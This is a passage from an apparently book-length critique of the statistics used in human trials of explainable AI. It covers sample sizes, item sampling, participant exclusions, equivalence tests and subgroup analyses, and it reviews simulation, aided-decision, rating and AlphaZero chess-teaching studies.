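If the machine-written explanations of circuits raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about three times in ten. Its null result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but it is good evidence against a benefit as large as the one in the chemistry trial.

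The circuit trial analysed 144 people in three groups, which is not unusually small. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations of AI decisions, used a power analysis to set its sample size. Detecting a medium-sized effect among three groups required 159 people, 53 in each group.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 studies that tested explanations of AI systems on people. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers whose explanations had been tested on people, and 13 of those did not report how many people took part.

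A power analysis requires an estimate of how much scores will vary. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a software framework for such studies, estimates this from the answers of earlier participants who did the same tasks. Anyone planning a new trial with the grandparent program could use the kinship and chemistry scores in the same way.

### Questions are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised how his colleagues analysed experiments on words. Suppose that people recognise twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. Testing more people makes it more certain that these nouns are easier to recognise than these verbs, but another twenty of each might give the opposite result. To generalise to all nouns and verbs, a researcher has to treat the words as a sample, just like the people. Clark called the failure to do so the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

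His remedy combined two test statistics, F₁, which treats only the people as a sample, and F₂, which treats only the words as one:

```
min F′  =  (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)
```

Min F′ is always smaller than either F₁ or F₂. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) give an example of an effect that is significant by F₁ and marginal by F₂ but has a p-value of 0.195 by min F′. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that using F₁ or F₂ alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases.

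Raaijmakers and colleagues replied to Clark in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999). According to Schuurman, they argued that researchers often match their items carefully across conditions instead of drawing them at random, which greatly reduces the bias. Trials of learned programs usually go further by giving both groups the same questions, so a hard question lowers both averages and cancels out of the difference.

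What does not cancel is variation in how much the program helps. It may help a lot on a question about a great-grandparent, which catches people who think that p means "ancestor", and not at all on a question that everyone gets right. Suppose that in the chemistry domain the benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The uncertainty in the explanatory effect of 37 points then has two parts:

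```
from sampling people:               9.9 points
from sampling 7 questions:          25 / √7             =   9.4 points
together:                           √(9.9² + 9.4²)      =  13.7 points
```

Recruiting more students would reduce only the first part. With 32 questions, the second part would fall to 4.4 points. The figure of 25 is invented, and the published averages can't show whether it is too high. The questions were also not a random sample. Most of these trials had five to eight questions per task, so their results may depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

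A mixed-effects model takes both samples into account at once. In place of an average for each person, it uses every single answer:

```
log-odds of a right answer  =  overall average
                            +  effect of the program           (explained group only)
                            +  this person's ability
                            +  this question's easiness
                            +  extra help on this question     (explained group only)
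```

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The model treats the last three terms as random draws from a population of people or of questions and estimates how widely each varies. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of reasoning, explains that a classical analysis of variance can handle only one such source of variation, usually the people. Statisticians call the terms for ability and easiness random intercepts, and the term for extra help a random slope.

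The term for ability would also have corrected the analysis of the sorting trial, which apparently treated each person's eight answers as independent. The term for extra help matters most for the explanatory effect, because without it the model would still understate the uncertainty about new questions. Seven questions are too few to estimate this term well, which is another reason to use about thirty.

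### Who gets dropped

Every one of the trials left some people out of the analysis.

| Trial | Whom the researchers left out | When they measured this | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Three who did not finish, and six who answered "don't know" to more than half the questions | During the test | 78 of 87 |
| Chemistry | One who worked out the rule from the data | After the study of the data, in one group only | 42 of 43 |
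| Island Game | Those more than one standard deviation from the mean on the first test | Before the explanations | 58 of 90 |
| Sorting | Those more than one standard deviation from the mean on a reasoning test | Before the lessons | 79 of 124 |
| Circuits | Six who averaged more than 120 seconds per question | After the explanations | 144 of 150 |

When researchers exclude participants matters more than how many they exclude. A rule applied before anyone has seen an explanation removes the same kinds of people from both groups, but a rule applied afterwards may not, because the explanation can influence who stays.

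Excluding participants who give up can make a useless program seem to help. Suppose two groups of 40 each contain 20 people who would score 80 per cent and 20 who would score 30 per cent. One group sees the program, written in Prolog, which has no effect on understanding. If everyone attempted the questions, both groups would average 55 per cent. But ten of the weaker people who see the program find the Prolog discouraging and tick "don't know" throughout. If the experimenter drops them, their group averages 63 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the other group.

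The same rule can hide a real benefit when the self-learners are the ones who give up. If six of the 21 self-learners in the chemistry trial scored zero by ticking "don't know", dropping them would raise the group's average from 1.76 to 2.47 and reduce the gap from 2.57 questions to 1.86. Muggleton and colleagues did not apply this rule to the chemistry scores, but they had applied it in the kinship trial, where students with private names may have been more likely to give up. If so, the exclusions made public names look less useful than they were.

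Dropping the student who found the chemistry rule creates a different problem, because the researchers could remove a strong student from only one group. The group that saw the rules immediately probably also included people who could have found them unaided, but they had no chance to show it.

In the circuit trial, a confusing explanation could have slowed some people enough for Ai and colleagues to exclude them, but excluding six people out of 150 is unlikely to have changed the result much. People who leave a trial early can bias the result in the same way. In the Island Game trial at Bamberg, for example, the four self-learners who stayed to the end may have been unusually persistent.

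The rule that Ai and colleagues used in the Island Game avoids this bias, but it discarded more than a third of the participants. The trial could instead have kept everyone and adjusted the final scores for the first-test scores. If the two tests had a correlation of 0.5, a trial with all 90 people in two equal groups could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.51 times the standard deviation of the unadjusted final scores. With only the middle 58, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.67 times that standard deviation, even after allowing for the smaller variation among them. Keeping people who can't improve would dilute the average benefit, so the gain in sensitivity would be smaller in practice, but the result would apply to the whole population.

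### When a trial finds no difference

One hypothesis in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* was that explanations of merging would not help people merge, because the explained rules take no less effort to apply than the basic solution. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the researchers recorded the hypothesis as confirmed. Ai and colleagues had reasoned in the same way about wins in one move. But a non-significant difference does not show that an explanation has no effect, because a test with very few participants is likely to miss an effect even if there is one.

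An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter chooses the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The experimenter can claim equivalence if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure uses two tests, one for each end, each with a 5 per cent risk of error.

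Muggleton and colleagues predicted that the two chemistry groups would score the same once both had seen the rules, and the difference of 0.91 was not significant. However, the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 2.0, so an equivalence test with a margin of one question out of seven fails.

The circuit trial could not have passed a strict test whatever its result. Even if the self-learners and the readers of machine-written explanations had scored exactly the same on average, the interval would have been:

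```
0  ±  1.645 × √(1/40 + 1/62)   =   −0.33 to 0.33 standard deviations
```

This is too wide for a margin of 0.3. With that margin, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 190 people per group when the true difference is zero. An experimenter who wants to show only that the explanation has no useful benefit, and does not need to rule out harm, can test the upper end alone with about 140 per group.

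The choice of margin is a practical judgement. A laboratory that has to pay an expert to write each explanation might ignore a gain of five percentage points, while one that gets its explanations free might not. The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because afterwards they could always find one that the result satisfies.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis before collecting the data. The checklist in *OpenHEXAI* has entries for a link to the pre-registration and the exact criteria for including participants. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan in advance. *Perceptual effects of Arabic grammatical gender on occupational expectations*, for example, specifies the models the researchers will fit, which include random effects for both participants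 and items.

The pre-registered comparisons in the circuit trial found no significant differences (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water flow and 0.41 for lists). The expert's short text showed a benefit only in analyses that the researchers label exploratory. On circuits, the benefit appeared among people who had done well on the first question. On lists, it appeared among those in this group who had also spent longer reading, and on water flow, among those who had read quickly, when the analysis was limited to difficult questions (p = 0.052 against self-learning).

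There are 36 possible analyses, from two levels of initial performance, three choices of readers (all, slow or quick), two choices of questions and three domains. If no explanation had any effect, about two of these analyses would still be significant at the 5 per cent level. It is also hard to see why the text should help slow readers in one domain and quick readers in another.

Statistically significant benefits found in small subgroups tend to be overestimates. The circuit trial had only about 19 high performers in each group, so a difference had to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation to reach significance. The reported advantage of the expert's text over self-learning was 1.08 standard deviations, but the true figure is probably a good deal smaller. A new trial could pre-register this one comparison and measure initial performance before giving the explanations. If 39 per cent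 of people again counted as high performers, the trial would need about 330 recruits across the two groups to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

The sorting trial also reported selected results. For each of its four groups, the article gives the change in use of only one sorting method. According to a note, the researchers analysed other methods too but presented the most distinctive results. The p-value of 0.031 for quick sort would be stronger evidence if they had named quick sort in advance.

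Exploratory analyses are still worth doing because they can suggest hypotheses that researchers hadn't thought of when they planned the study. Researchers then have to test those hypotheses with new participants.

### From one program to many

Clark's argument applies to programs as well as to words. The chemistry trial tested one program that Metagol had learned. With a thousand students instead of 43, it would have measured the effect of that program's four rules very precisely, but it would not have shown whether people would benefit from the next program Metagol produced.

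Muggleton and colleagues hypothesized that ILP can generate rules that meet the ultra-strong criterion. One successful program is enough to support that hypothesis, but not the claim that a system's programs usually help people. In the Island Game, three rules from the same system had different results with the same participants, which is reason to expect large differences between programs.

Suppose that the effects of a system's programs vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that people's scores vary with a standard deviation of 30. An experimenter with 640 participants could use them in two ways:

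| Design | Uncertainty (standard error) in the system's average effect |
|---|---|
| 1 program, 320 people per group | 20 points |
| 16 programs, 20 people per group for each | 5.5 points |

The second design estimates each program's effect poorly, but it is far better for judging the system. It can also show which features of a program, such as its length or use of recursion, go with larger benefits. Fewer participants would be needed if each studied several programs, as the kinship students did. The experimenter would vary the order and choose at random which programs each participant sees and which they have to work out from data.

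To draw programs at random, researchers need a population to draw from, and the right choice is not obvious. They could run the system on every problem in a published collection of learning problems and sample at random from the programs it produces. The conclusion would then apply to problems like those in the collection, which may be shorter and tidier than the ones scientists bring to such systems. If researchers instead choose programs that look suitable for teaching, they exclude the ones that people are least likely to understand.

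Peters and Carman found that studies also overgeneralize from their participants. In 150 of the 220 studies they reviewed, the conclusions referred to users or humans in general, or otherwise went well beyond the people who had taken part. They found no sign that the studies with broader conclusions had larger samples. A careful report of the chemistry trial would limit its conclusion to cognitive science students who know Prolog and to one set of four rules.

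## Other ways to test whether people understand a model

An experimenter could test whether a chemist understands Metagol's four rules in other ways than the chemistry trial did. The experimenter could ask the chemist to predict the program's answer for a new pair of substances, or to say how its answer would change if one reaction were removed from the list. The experimenter could also check whether the chemist notices a case that the program gets wrong, measure how well the chemist decides with the program on the screen, or ask how clear the rules are. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have used all five tests, mostly on models that nobody could read as a program.

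The table compares them with the ultra-strong test, as the studies in this section used them.

| Test | What participants do | Model or explanation in view | Right answer | Comparison without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-strong | Classify new cases | No | The true one | A separate group with the raw data |
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output for a new input | In some studies | The model's | The same people earlier, a separate group, or none |
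| Counterfactual simulation | Predict the output after a change to the input | Yes | The model's | The same people earlier |
| Error detection | Correct the model when it is wrong | Yes | The true one | People who see only the model's outputs, or no model |
| Aided decision | Make their own judgement with the model's help | Yes | The true one | People with no model |
| Rating | Say how clear or helpful the explanation is | Yes | None | Other kinds of explanation |

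### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its output. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), DARPA, the US military's research agency, used this definition in its explainable AI programme, and early evaluations relied on controlled studies with people.

Simulation tests suit anyone who has to deal with a model whether or not it is right. Someone applying for a loan wants to know what the bank's model will decide, and they can't learn that from a good estimate of their chance of repaying. The experimenter also needs no separate source of correct answers, because running the model gives the answer to every question.

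Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on five explanation methods, one of which combined the other four. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting.

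Before seeing any explanations, the students were right about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes, counting forward and counterfactual tests together. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 20. The combined method, which gave people the most information, raised it by 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations. But the students had also studied the examples twice and answered the questions twice, so the comparison has the same weakness as the before-and-after comparison in the chemistry trial. The researchers also made 20 overlapping comparisons, of which two were significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032), and chance alone would produce one on average. The results are therefore weak evidence that any of the methods helped and, because the margins of error were around ten points,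 also weak evidence that the others failed.

One of their examples shows how a correct explanation can leave people unable to predict a model's output. The network had classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive. Replacing several words, including "bittersweet", changed the output to negative. A method called Anchor, which looks for conditions under which an output will almost certainly stay the same, had given the presence of "bittersweet" as its only condition, so its explanation was compatible with either output for the edited review. After seeing explanations from the various methods, people predicted the new output correctly in only 7 of 13 answers.

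More recent studies have tested language models' explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with answers from GPT-4, by then an old model. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of each question, which might, for example, ask whether some birds fly instead of whether all birds do. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

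With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is 14 more right answers in 700 and could well be due to chance. Their confidence in their predictions rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hong and Roth say in their abstract that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people as well as for language-model judges. The judges gained 15 points or more on average, but the result for people does not support the claim.

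The way the researchers altered the questions affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people were right on about 82 per cent of the questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some", and on about 36 per cent of those that contradicted an assumption in the original. Explanations raised the second figure to 40 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

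People can also predict a model's answers well while having the wrong idea of how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people artificial curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting marked the part of each curve that the AI had supposedly used. For one group the highlighting was exactly right, and for the other three it overlapped with the correct part by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

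People with 70 or 55 per cent overlap predicted worse than people with perfect highlighting. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, as one might expect with about 50 people per group. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI had used, some of those who had made accurate predictions described the wrong one. They may have relied on another feature that usually accompanied the AI's answer, or used the right one without being able to describe it. New curves on which the two features implied different answers would distinguish these explanations, as near misses do for the grandparent program.

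Baer and colleagues treat understanding as a set of abilities, none of which captures it fully. I think simulation scores should be read the same way. A high score is good evidence that people can predict what the model will do on cases like those in the test, but weaker evidence that they know its rule. The study also had no group without highlighting, so it measures what people lose when an explanation is inaccurate, but not how much they gain from an accurate one.

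### Pricing flats with a faulty formula

Someone who perfectly predicts a model's outputs gets full marks in a simulation test, but if the model is wrong, they may make worse decisions than someone who has never seen it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, examined this in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of flats in New York. The simpler of their two models was:

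```
price  =  $350,000 × bathrooms  +  $1,000 × square feet  +  a constant
```

The other model used six more features, such as the distance to the subway. The two models gave the same predictions for ordinary flats when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

In the first experiment, one of the five groups had no model. Each of the other four saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for, so the people without a model were a data-only group. For each new flat, the groups with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

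People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who had seen only the model's outputs. In this case, showing people how the model worked made them less able to predict it, perhaps because they had eight terms to add up. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but their second experiment gave the same result.

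People with any of the models estimated the prices of ordinary flats better than people without one, though less accurately than the model itself. People who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model. This is a good reason not to measure understanding by aided decisions, since a person can improve by copying a number without knowing where it came from. If a hospital wants better diagnoses and will always have the model available, an aided decision is the right test, but it measures how useful the model is to the hospital and reveals little about what the doctors have understood.

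The last flats in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if the flat has only one bedroom, so its predictions for these flats were too high. Someone who had learned the formula could accurately work out its predictions, but also needed to reject them as too high.

| Experiment | People | Main change to the procedure | Effect of seeing the formula on the one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat |
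|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | People corrected the model less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected the model less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing of a model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction, and half of the people saw a warning about unusual flats | People corrected the model less without the warning, with no significant difference when they saw it |

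The researchers had invented the flat with three bathrooms, so it had no true price. They measured correction by how far people moved away from the model's prediction. A flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms was real, so people's estimates can be compared directly with its price. In the first two experiments, people without a model estimated that price best, people who saw only the model's outputs came next, and people who saw its formula did worst.

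Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't see the formula assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and so guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Their own estimates stayed close to that guess. If so, misunderstanding the model helped them avoid its error.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing, and people who saw the formula still corrected less. The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat's layout, and that the warning countered this by drawing their attention to the layout. But the warning would also help people who had noticed the layout and trusted the formula anyway, because it told them to take the layout into account. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking participants afterwards how many bedrooms and bathrooms the flat had.

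A pilot for the third experiment came closer to Michie's question than any of the four experiments did. People first estimated the price of a flat, then saw the model and its prediction, and then moved on to the next flat. Those who had the two-feature formula began to make first estimates closer to the model's prediction. They had apparently learned the formula and were applying it to new flats without help. The researchers needed first estimates that the model had not influenced, so they changed the design. This is the result to follow up in an ultra-strong test, which would compare the first estimates with the actual prices, and with the first estimates of people who had seen the same flats and sale prices but no formula.

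Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people for both the model's answer and the right one, a method that also works for learned programs. The cases that the program gets wrong are the informative ones. With the faulty grandfather rule, for example, an experimenter could ask people whether the program will say that Matilda is Harry's grandfather, and whether that is true.

| Predicts the program's wrong answer | Gives the right answer | Likely explanation |
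|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Knows the program and sees where it fails |
| Yes | No | Has learned the program and believes it |
| No | Yes | Knows the subject but not the program |
| No | No | Knows neither, or is following another wrong rule |

A simulation test records only the first column, and an ultra-strong test records only the second. Neither test would distinguish a person who trusts a faulty program from one who understands its faults.

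### Asking people how clear a model is

Ratings are the easiest test to run, because the experimenter needs no new cases or right answers. They can also show that an explanation is putting people off. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several kinds of help with loan decisions. Users who received counterfactual explanations, which describe how an outcome would change if the applicant's details were different, understood their explanations less well than users who saw which features had mattered (p = 0.015). Six participants, though, described the counterfactual explanations as helpful and easy to read.

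People may rate an explanation highly without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal's students rated explanations from 1 to 7 by how well they showed why the network had produced its output. The combined method received one of the highest ratings, 5.1, on the income data, although it hardly changed the accuracy of students' predictions there. Across all methods, the researchers found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so a small positive relationship is possible.

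In the study by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group whose highlighting was entirely correct. People outside a laboratory usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell whether their impression of it is reliable. Muggleton and colleagues add that how well people already understand the subject may bias their self-reports.

Stated confidence doesn't always match behaviour. In the first experiment with flats, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw only the eight-feature model's outputs, but they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely.

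Comparing the confidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers with their accuracy suggests that the explanations made them overconfident. In a survey alone, they would look like satisfied users.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

None of these tests requires people to get better at anything once the model is taken away. A study of chess players did, and it resembles what Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped to do with endgame specialists in the 1980s. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach ideas from AlphaZero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

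AlphaZero contains no rules that a person could read, so the researchers looked for concepts in its internal activity. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations and prefers one of them. The activity of one layer of the network at a given position is a list of numbers, z. The researchers treated a concept as a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred continuation a higher total than a rejected one:

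```
make  |v₁| + |v₂| + …  as small as possible

such that   v · z(preferred)  ≥  v · z(rejected)    at each step
```

Keeping the sum small makes most of the weights zero, so the concept involves as little of the network as possible. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids. They then searched for other positions in which the same v separated good continuations from bad ones, and used those positions as puzzles.

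They kept only concepts that an early version of AlphaZero lacked and could learn from such positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They removed 27 per cent of the rest because those concepts fitted human games too well. Fewer than one candidate in fifty remained, so the study tested the concepts that looked most teachable and gives little evidence about the rest of what AlphaZero had learned.

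Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts without help. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
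| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, and in one continuation this let White give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept and two of the next four.

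Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. But for whole-number changes that match those counts and the total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error is at least about 0.32. Even that minimum gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate and much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were correct.

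The study had no control group. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations, and nobody took both tests without a lesson in between or spent the same time on other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, but consider this less likely with grandmasters, who look for such moves all the time. That is reasonable, but a player who has just seen twelve puzzles with surprising answers has good reason to distrust the obvious move in the next one.

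The researchers used a control when they taught the early version of AlphaZero. Any lessons from a stronger player might improve its play, so they trained it either on positions that illustrated a concept or on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned the concept faster from the positions that illustrated it. Any lessons from a stronger player might also improve the grandmasters' play, but the researchers made no such comparison for them.

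Scoring players by whether they choose AlphaZero's move can misjudge their understanding. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), mentions that in the last phase players often discussed AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong. They may have learned the idea but doubted that it applied. Players can also find the right move without fully seeing the reason for it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first phase but missed further points of the plan behind it, and later failed a new puzzle on the same concept.

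The grandmasters also never received the concept in words or symbols. They saw positions and continuations and had to work out what these had in common. The study would therefore not satisfy Michie's criterion even if the improvement were beyond doubt. It is evidence about how much experts can learn from examples that a machine selected.

Each player could serve as their own control, since a second group of world champions would be hard to recruit. An experimenter could test a grandmaster on four concepts, teach two of them chosen at random, spend the same amount of time showing the grandmaster random positions from AlphaZero's games, and then test all four again. Practice and a general taste for strange moves should raise the scores on all four concepts, while learning the concepts should raise only the scores on the two that were taught.
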